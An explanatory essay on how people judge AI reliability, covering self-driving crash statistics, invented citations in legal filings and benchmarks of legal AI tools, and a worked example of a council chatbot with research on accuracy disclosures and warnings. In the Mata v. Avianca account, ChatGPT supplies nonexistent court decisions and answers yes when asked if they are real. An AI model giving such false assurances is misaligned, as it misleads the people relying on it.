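In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. At the time, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drove about 275 million miles without a death, there would be 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. That distance is three divided by the death rate, a calculation that works for any run without failures. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. A single death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

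Passengers and video makers cover tiny distances by comparison.

| Evidence, with no deaths | Miles | Highest death rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger taking two five-mile rides a week for a year | 520 | 530,000 times the human rate |
| A video channel with 1,000 hours of driving at 25 miles an hour | 25,000 | 11,000 times the human rate |
| A thousand such passengers, every one of them reporting back | 520,000 | 530 times the human rate |
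| Kalra and Paddock's distance | 275 million | The human rate |

A car that killed someone every million miles on average would be about 90 times as deadly as human drivers. It would still have a better than 97% chance of driving the video channel's 25,000 miles without a death.

Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, objects that the calculation should use fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That change only raises the distance to about 290 million miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes the more serious objection that every company takes precautions before putting a car on the road, so miles without a crash add to confidence that engineers already have. This argument helps a regulator who can inspect the precautions, but not a passenger deciding whether to get in.

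### What the crash counts show

Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so they allow a useful comparison much sooner. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes one regularly. In June, Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, through March, with human driving in the same five areas over the same period. The company gave the reductions in crashes as percentages, and Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reported how many fewer crashes they represent. Together, these figures imply roughly the following counts.

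| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's taxis | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| An airbag deployed | 370 | 70 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 860 | 155 | 82% |

Luck could easily have made the three one or eight, but the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between about 82% and 99%. The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

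Deaths alone are still too few to compare. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles.

These figures call for caution because Waymo produces them itself. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review, that part of it was a collaboration with the insurer Swiss Re, and that federal safety authorities receive the fleet's crash reports. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed an earlier release covering nearly 100 million miles and found 91% fewer serious crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). Slotkin used Waymo's data, so his analysis checks the company's calculations but not the counts behind them.

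Some safety advocates also call the data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Analysts quoted by Quartz note that the taxis drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would do better than the benchmark. These objections are fair, but even removing half of the 48 expected crashes would leave 24, compared with Waymo's 3. The figures are strong evidence about Waymo's taxis on the streets where they operate, but they don't apply to snowy mountain roads or other companies' cars.

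### Viral incidents and first rides

A single incident can change opinion quickly. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018.

Later incidents had no such visible effect. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. AAA's figure fell from 68% in early 2023 to 66% a year later and 61% in 2025. In San Francisco, support for driverless taxis rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group. Residents had seen the incidents on the news, but they had also seen the taxis drive past every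 day without hitting anyone.

In a 2025 study by the research company J.D. Power, 76% of people who had ridden in driverless taxis were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of the general public. Some of that gap must have existed before the rides, because nervous people are less likely to book one.

Riders are probably right to be confident in driverless taxis, but their own rides don't justify that confidence. Riders can tell whether the car brakes smoothly, stops in a sensible place and copes with a double-parked van, but a taxi ten times as likely to kill someone could make an equally good impression.

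Video can also reveal faults that don't appear in crash figures. In September 2025 someone filmed a Waymo in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported about twenty similar cases recorded by its bus cameras, and Waymo recalled its software in December. No child had been hurt, so the fault would not have shown up in injury counts.

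### Cars that still need a driver

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are the best known. Owners post long videos of drives in which they hardly touch the wheel. Like Tesla's own 2016 video, these show what the car can do with an attentive driver ready to step in, so viewers can learn little from them about how it would drive alone.

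An owner who has to take over from the car once every 1,000 miles could easily go a month without intervening. If one in ten missed takeovers ended in a crash, an owner who stopped watching would crash about once every 10,000 miles. Human drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Without supervision, a system that seemed nearly perfect to its owner would be about fifty times as dangerous as an ordinary driver.

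Many Tesla owners stop thinking of themselves as supervisors of Autopilot. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 42% of regular users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot that examined 956 crashes. It identified 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part. The agency could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The investigation did not compare crashes per mile with and without Autopilot, so it doesn't show that Autopilot users crash more often than other drivers.

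NHTSA also objected to the way Tesla used owners' stories. In May 2024 it asked the company to reconsider social media posts such as one endorsing a man who had used Full Self-Driving to get to hospital during a heart attack. Anyone who copied him would be using the system without a driver fit to supervise it, though the story may well be true and the car may have saved his life. Unlike praise for a driverless taxi, praise for a driver-assistance system can make the driving less safe, because the system relies on a driver who may become less careful.

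### From one invented brief to 2,334 cases

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, was working on Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca over a knee injury. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from his family and thought it was a "super search engine". It gave him court decisions that did not exist, and when he asked whether they were real, it answered yes. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, and news outlets around the world reported the case.

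Willison had expected the story to deter lawyers from making the same mistake, but Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since found thousands of similar cases. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| End of 2025 | 712 |
| May 2026 | 1,398 |
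| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The number of new cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings may have peaked. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models. But the latest figures are probably too low, because some cases are found late. Of the 2,334 cases now in the database, 944 are from before 2026, yet it held 712 when 2025 ended. About 230 older cases evidently came to light later, and the same will probably happen with recent ones.

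Charlotin thinks there are not many cases "all things considered", and he is right when they are compared with the millions of documents that courts receive. But the database contains only what a judge noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI went unchallenged, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company.

### Why the warning was not enough

More people use AI for legal work every year. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If five times as many lawyers use chatbots and each is half as likely to file an invented case, courts will see two and a half times as many invented cases. When everyone in an office uses a tool, a newcomer learns that using it is normal but may not see how much checking the others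 do. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the lawyers in the database picked up the habit of using AI from colleagues.

Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers, and they may never have heard of Schwartz. By Vaquill's count in October, 885 of the 1,492 American cases involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number of cases involving lawyers has grown quickly, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

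Some lawyers took the warning seriously but thought it applied only to ChatGPT. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* quotes one who had hesitated to use AI because of "horror stories", until a company called Eve gave presentations to the firm and assured staff that its product had safeguards. LexisNexis, one of the two largest legal research companies, had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations in a post. A lawyer who cited that promise in defence of an error-filled brief still had to pay $3,500. LexisNexis later removed the phrase.

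Lawyers in trouble have a reason to blame a vendor, and LLRX found the main companies somewhat more cautious than it had expected. Harvey, for example, seems never to have promised perfect output. But specialist tools do carry risk. Of the 117 cases involving American lawyers in which Vaquill found the tool named, about 57 involved ChatGPT and 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which is safer, since nobody knows how much lawyers use each.

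Workload probably matters too. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University studied 114 American cases involving lawyers in 2025 and found that about 90% of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms, where fewer people can check a brief. Part of that figure reflects the large share of American lawyers who work in small firms. Lawyers' own explanations are less useful, because the lawyers are trying to avoid punishment. One blamed malware on his computer, according to Charlotin.

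Training does not always help. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his brief did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

Personal experience can also reassure people when it shouldn't. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* and found that GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its legal citations wrong, significantly more than an earlier model. If those errors fall at random, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one. A lawyer who checks only two of the ten will find nothing wrong 87% of the time, and may then check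 none in the next brief.

### Testing the specialist tools

In 2024, Stanford researchers ran the first systematic test of vendors' claims that searching a legal database before answering prevented made-up answers. They put more than 200 questions to tools that work this way. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools did better than GPT-4 but still made things up. In that test, LexisNexis's assistant hallucinated in 17% of answers, Westlaw's in 33% and GPT-4 in 43% (*IslamicLegalBench*, 2026).

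People still cite those percentages as if they were current. LLRX calls people who use them against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe", because the tools have improved greatly. Newer tests are a better guide, although their definitions of a correct answer differ.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the American states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and LexisNexis's got 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. A research tool called STARA scored 83%. Some of STARA's apparent errors were laws that government lawyers had missed when compiling the answers, and correcting for this raised its score to 92%. But the researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, concentrated these corrections on its results, so the commercial tools may have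 done better than their scores suggest.

Human lawyers make many mistakes too. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with lawyers on 200 research questions. One vendor reported through Business Wire that its product was 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%. According to LawSites (2025), the four products scored within four points of one another. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the comparison did not include the market leaders.

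A year later, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Legal Research Bench*, counting an answer as correct only if it met every requirement set by practising attorneys and all its sources checked out. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of 413 questions, although it earned 85% of the available partial credit. Occasional misses can produce a gap this large. The average question had about nine requirements, and a model that meets each one 90% of the time, independently, will meet all nine only 39% of the time. Nobody tested human lawyers against this standard, so these results don't contradict the earlier one. Companies have since released stronger models.

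Current tools may invent fewer cases but still misuse real ones. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Software also catches some errors much more easily than others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a GPT-5 system that could search legal databases caught every nonexistent case and 84% of real cases cited for something they don't support. It caught only 18% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Legal AI that invents fewer cases could therefore look more reliable than it is.

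### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay began as a chatbot that helped drivers appeal parking tickets. In 2016 its founder, Joshua Browder, said it had won 160,000 of 250,000 cases, and newspapers repeated the claim. That is a success rate of 64%, but readers couldn't tell how many drivers would have won by writing their own letters.

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers they could sue for assault without a human lawyer. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a lawyer's or hired lawyers to assess the quality of that work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The final order, issued in early 2025, bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

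Drivers who used the service to appeal a ticket soon learned whether they had won, so their recommendations were some evidence that it worked. A customer who used it to write a contract might not learn of a flaw for years, if ever.

### Who finds the mistake

Court filings get more scrutiny than almost any other legal work, because an opponent gains by finding an error and a judge reads both sides. Yet Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that judges have begun to admonish lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings. Wills, leases and advice to tenants usually have no opponent reading them.

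If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that her landlord is entitled to keep the deposit, she will probably give up. She may even tell friends that it saved her the cost of a lawyer.

| Use | Who is likely to notice an error | Is there a count? | What a satisfied user can vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Anyone in or near a crash | Yes, with miles driven | Comfort, waiting times, odd manoeuvres |
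| Driver assistance | The driver, if watching | Crashes, but usually without comparable miles | How it behaves with an attentive driver |
| AI in a court filing | A judge or an opponent, sometimes | Only of the cases that judges write about | Speed, and how the writing reads |
| Legal advice outside court | Often nobody | No | Speed, clarity and reassurance |

Someone choosing a driverless taxi can ignore most stories and look up how that company's crashes in that city compare with those of human drivers. For legal work, a user can check whether a case exists with a free tool such as CourtListener's Citation Lookup, but must read the decision to see whether it supports the point. A colleague who has checked every citation this way for six months, and found that two of 400 were invented, can offer a rough error rate, similar to a crash rate.

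## Correcting a reputation that is wrong

A hospital, council or company may need to change what thousands of people believe about an AI system when some trust it too much and others too little. This takes five steps: measuring how reliable people think the system is at each task, comparing those beliefs with test results, finding the claim that led to each mismatch, publishing a correction, and measuring beliefs again.

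### Finding the gap

Suppose an English town council has a chatbot that answers questions about bin collection days, parking permits and discounts on council tax, a local property tax. The council shows 400 randomly chosen residents some sample questions and asks how many out of 100 similar questions the chatbot would answer correctly. The sample includes people who have never used the chatbot, because they know it only by reputation. The council also tests the chatbot on 300 real questions on each topic.

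| Kind of question | Right answers residents expect, out of 100 | Right answers in the test, out of 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin days | 70 | 97 | 27 too low |
| Parking permits | 75 | 76 | About right |
| Council tax discounts | 72 | 54 | 18 too high |

On average, residents expect 72 right answers and the chatbot gives 76, so one general question about trust would not have revealed a problem. A campaign to raise trust would worsen residents' overconfidence in its answers about discounts, and a general warning would worsen their excessive doubt about its answers on bin days.

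The council then asks people what they have heard about the chatbot. A third of them mention a screenshot in which it gave the wrong bin day for Christmas week. On average, this group expects the chatbot to answer 58 out of 100 bin-day questions correctly, while everyone else expects 76. Even if the screenshot caused that whole difference, a perfect correction would raise the overall average only from 70 to 76, which is still 21 points too low. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as a general distrust of chatbots. The council can test a correction by showing a draft to a random half of a new sample and comparing the two halves' estimates.

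The council itself may have made the claim behind the gap on discounts. If its leaflets say that the chatbot "knows every council rule", it should replace them first.

### Publishing how often a system is right

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar et al., 2024) tested whether disclosing an AI's success rate stops people from relying on it when it is often wrong. In the study, 545 Americans read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Each participant guessed the honest contestant in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and half of the participants were told how many.

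| AI was right about | Switched to its guess, rate hidden | Switched, rate disclosed | Change in accuracy after advice, rate hidden | Change, rate disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 2 in 5 | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 3 in 5 | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When people weren't shown how accurate the advisers were, they relied on the worst about as much as on the best, because they expected any of them to be right about three times in five. Showing the accuracy figures reduced reliance on the two advisers that were right less often than that and hardly affected reliance on the one that was right about that often.

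The evidence that disclosure made people more accurate is weaker. With the worst adviser, people who knew its success rate ended up 25% accurate, and those who didn't ended up 26% accurate. The recovery appears only when people are compared with their own first guesses, which happened to be worse in the informed group. With the middle adviser, informed people did end up more accurate, at 44% against 38%. The disclosed figure also described exactly the five guesses people were about to see, whereas a real notice can only describe a past test.

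A model's published accuracy rate matters less once people see its results for themselves. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to use a model's help to predict whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in an earlier test, and told others nothing about its accuracy. People who were told 90% or 95% generally followed the model more often, although every group saw the same predictions.

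Yin and colleagues told people different figures for a model's accuracy, and after twenty dates everyone learned that it had got 80% right. The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before they learned this, and 1.4% afterwards. In a second experiment, the model got only 55% right, and afterwards the researchers could no longer detect a difference between people who had heard 60% and people who had heard 90%. In a third experiment, which compared stated rates of 50% and 90%, the claim still had an effect after people had seen the model do badly.

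Experience can therefore partly correct an inflated claim, but people may read too much into a few results. A model that gets 16 of 20 predictions right could have a true accuracy of about 56% to 94%. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same dating task and found that the accuracy people saw for themselves affected nearly every measure of trust more than the model's stated confidence in each prediction did. They describe relying so heavily on a small number of trials as potentially irrational.

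People also need to find out which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in the last trials without feedback, wrong advice changed people's answers 89% of the time when they had been unsure and 44% of the time when they had been confident. Reliance fell to about chance only among very confident people who learned the true answers. The chatbot's reputation on bin days should therefore improve by itself as more residents try it, because they can see whether the lorry comes, but its reputation on discounts will not, because residents mostly don't notice those mistakes.

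Stating a machine's accuracy as a bare percentage can raise trust when it should lower it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of people trying to detect deception, found that stating any accuracy for the machine, even 50%, increased trust in it. When the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency, stating 50% had almost the same effect as stating no accuracy.

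### Warning people about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had 175 students play doctors who sorted tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells. Students misjudged 13% of those samples if they had read that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was clearly more than chance, so the evidence that stating the error rate works better than stating the success rate is merely suggestive.

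In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. In a third, the same warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI. Warned people got 32% wrong and unwarned people 35%, compared with 4% for people working without AI. After the AI was switched off, people who had used it kept making some of its mistakes, with the warned group getting 15% wrong and the unwarned group 24%. Only the unwarned group did clearly worse than people who had never had the AI.

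The warning worked in one experiment and barely worked in the next, which makes it a weak tool. In the first experiment, students who had received no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. They still needed to know which suggestions to doubt. Naming the misleading kind of sample in the warning would have given them that information, but Vicente and Matute did not test this.

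*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a pre-registered experiment with 500 people in which information about risks lowered trust in chatbots for health questions without making people more confident about when to rely on them. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust. General warnings about chatbots could therefore lead people from trusting them too much to trusting them too little.

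*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) is more encouraging. A warning made people rate passages an AI had made up as less accurate, without lowering their ratings of genuine passages. The warning did not change how willing people were to share the passages.

People probably stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed reminder to verify the AI's advice. It suggests that disclaimers may work best for new users and short conversations, and that designers could show them only where error rates are high. The council could attach its warning to questions about discounts but not to those about bin days.

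### Before a claim spreads

Warning people before they see a misleading story can also help. In 2010 the psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang found that people relied less on a retracted claim if they had first read a detailed explanation of how such claims keep their influence. The explanation reduced this reliance without eliminating it, and a general reminder that the media do not always check facts did less. A company that knows its new model still miscounts letters could say so at launch, before anyone posts a screenshot of the mistake.

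Prompts can also make people think about accuracy before they share something. In a paper in *Nature*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that whether a headline was true strongly affected whether people judged it accurate but had little effect on whether they would share it, even though most said it was important to share only accurate news. As a remedy, the researchers first asked people to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline. When Pennycook and David Rand later pooled 20 experiments, such prompts had reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10%.

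These experiments used news headlines. A prompt helps only people who can recognise a false claim once they think about it, and few people can tell a genuine chatbot screenshot from a fake. A more specific question, such as "Do you know which version this is?", may work better, but it would need testing.

### A sample notice

A typical case can help people understand a statistic if it gives the same impression as the statistic. In 2001 the physician Peter Ubel and two colleagues asked people to choose between two treatments for heart disease, giving them each treatment's success rate and accounts from patients. Bypass surgery, the more successful treatment, was chosen by 44% of people when the accounts matched the rates and by 30% when the accounts did not.

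Nearly half of the chatbot's answers about discounts were wrong, so a typical mistake gives a fair impression of them. For bin days, the council would need to print 32 right answers beside every mistake. A notice about discounts could read:

> We tested version 4.2 of the council chatbot from 2 to 6 November 2026 on 300 questions that residents had asked about council tax discounts. It got 138 wrong, which is nearly half. In one typical mistake, a woman who shares a flat with one full-time student asked if she could get a discount. The chatbot said no because two adults live there, but she can get 25% off because full-time students don't count. We recommend checking any answer about discounts with the council tax office. We will test the chatbot again when the version changes.

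The notice gives errors as a count, names the kind of question, and tells residents what to do. No experiment has tested these features together, so the council should try the notice on a random half of residents first.

It should then ask a new sample the original questions some weeks later, because people forget statistics quickly. Withdrawing a false claim may not be enough, since people in the experiment on irrelevant stories were still influenced by stories they knew they should ignore. The notice has worked if expectations about discounts fall towards 54 while those about bin days hold steady or rise, but if both fall, the council has only made people warier.

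It should also check whether more residents ring the tax office before acting on an answer. It is best to measure belief and behaviour in separate samples, because Bhattacharya and colleagues found that asking people to estimate the AI's accuracy beforehand changed how often they followed the worst adviser. Paying people for accurate estimates seems unnecessary, as paid and unpaid participants gave similar estimates.

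### Persuading people with other people's use

The council might be tempted to raise trust in the bin-day answers by announcing how many residents use them. In a maze experiment, Alexander and colleagues found that other people's use swayed participants more than accuracy figures did, and they recommend sharing usage information to increase adoption.

*Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (Judek, 2023) provides evidence for both sides of this argument. In the experiment, 254 people had to forecast share prices and could choose an algorithm's forecasts over their own. All of them were told that the algorithm had come within 10% of the actual price in six cases out of ten. Some were also told that 36% of earlier participants had used it, and others were told that 71% had. In the group told the lower figure, 52% chose the algorithm, compared with 65% in the group told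 the higher figure.

Supporters of such messages can point out that people lose out when they refuse a good system. People who used the algorithm earned an average bonus of 83 cents, compared with 51 cents for those who relied on themselves, and 41% of participants turned it down. If 100 people heard the higher figure, about 13 more of them would use the algorithm, and each of those 13 would gain about 32 cents. In medicine, refusing a good system could mean a missed diagnosis.

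The objection is that the message would probably have worked just as well for a bad algorithm. Both of Judek's figures were true and described the same algorithm. They came from a pilot with 29 people, whom Judek split by how much they liked working with technology. In the half who liked it more, 36% had used the algorithm, compared with 71% in the other half. Anyone who wants to raise adoption can truthfully quote the group with the higher figure.

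*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who used algorithms more when a label described the algorithms as learning. This flattering label is misleading unless the system does improve.

Both sides should be able to accept a figure on use under certain conditions. An independent test must first show that the system does the task better than what people would otherwise rely on. The figure should cover everyone who tried the system, including those who gave up, and should come from a task where users can see mistakes. The publisher should print it beside the error rate and withdraw it if a later test goes badly. The council could then write the following about bin days, but nothing similar about discounts: "Of 2,000 residents who asked about bin days in September, 1,700 asked again in October. In our test, 9 of 300 answers were wrong."

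Alexander and colleagues also say that people perform better when they are given a reason to monitor an algorithm. An announcement that includes the error rate gives them such a reason.

### Incident lists and independent testers

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm involving AI, contains well over a thousand incidents, mostly from news coverage. The council can use it to identify kinds of failure to include in its own tests.

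Like a count of viral failures, a list of reported AI incidents gives no failure rate, because it doesn't record how often people use each system. If a chatbot's listed incidents rose from 200 to 300 in a year while its uses grew from 1 billion to 3 billion, the headline would be that incidents rose by half, although incidents per billion uses fell from 200 to 100. Even that rate would leave out unreported failures. NASA, which has long collected confidential reports of aviation incidents, warns people who use the reports not to infer rates from them, for much the same reason.

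AI companies could publish how many times their systems are used for each broad kind of task. Dividing the number of listed incidents by the number of uses would then give a rough rate of reported failures, much as Waymo's crash counts became informative because the company also publishes its mileage.

A council that assesses its own chatbot has a reason to be lenient, so an outside body is a better judge. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, buys the products it tests anonymously in ordinary shops so that manufacturers can't send it specially prepared samples. An AI tester could likewise use an ordinary account, so that it tests the version the public gets. It would have to repeat the test after every major update and keep some questions secret, which costs money every year. Whoever pays should have no say in which results the tester publishes.
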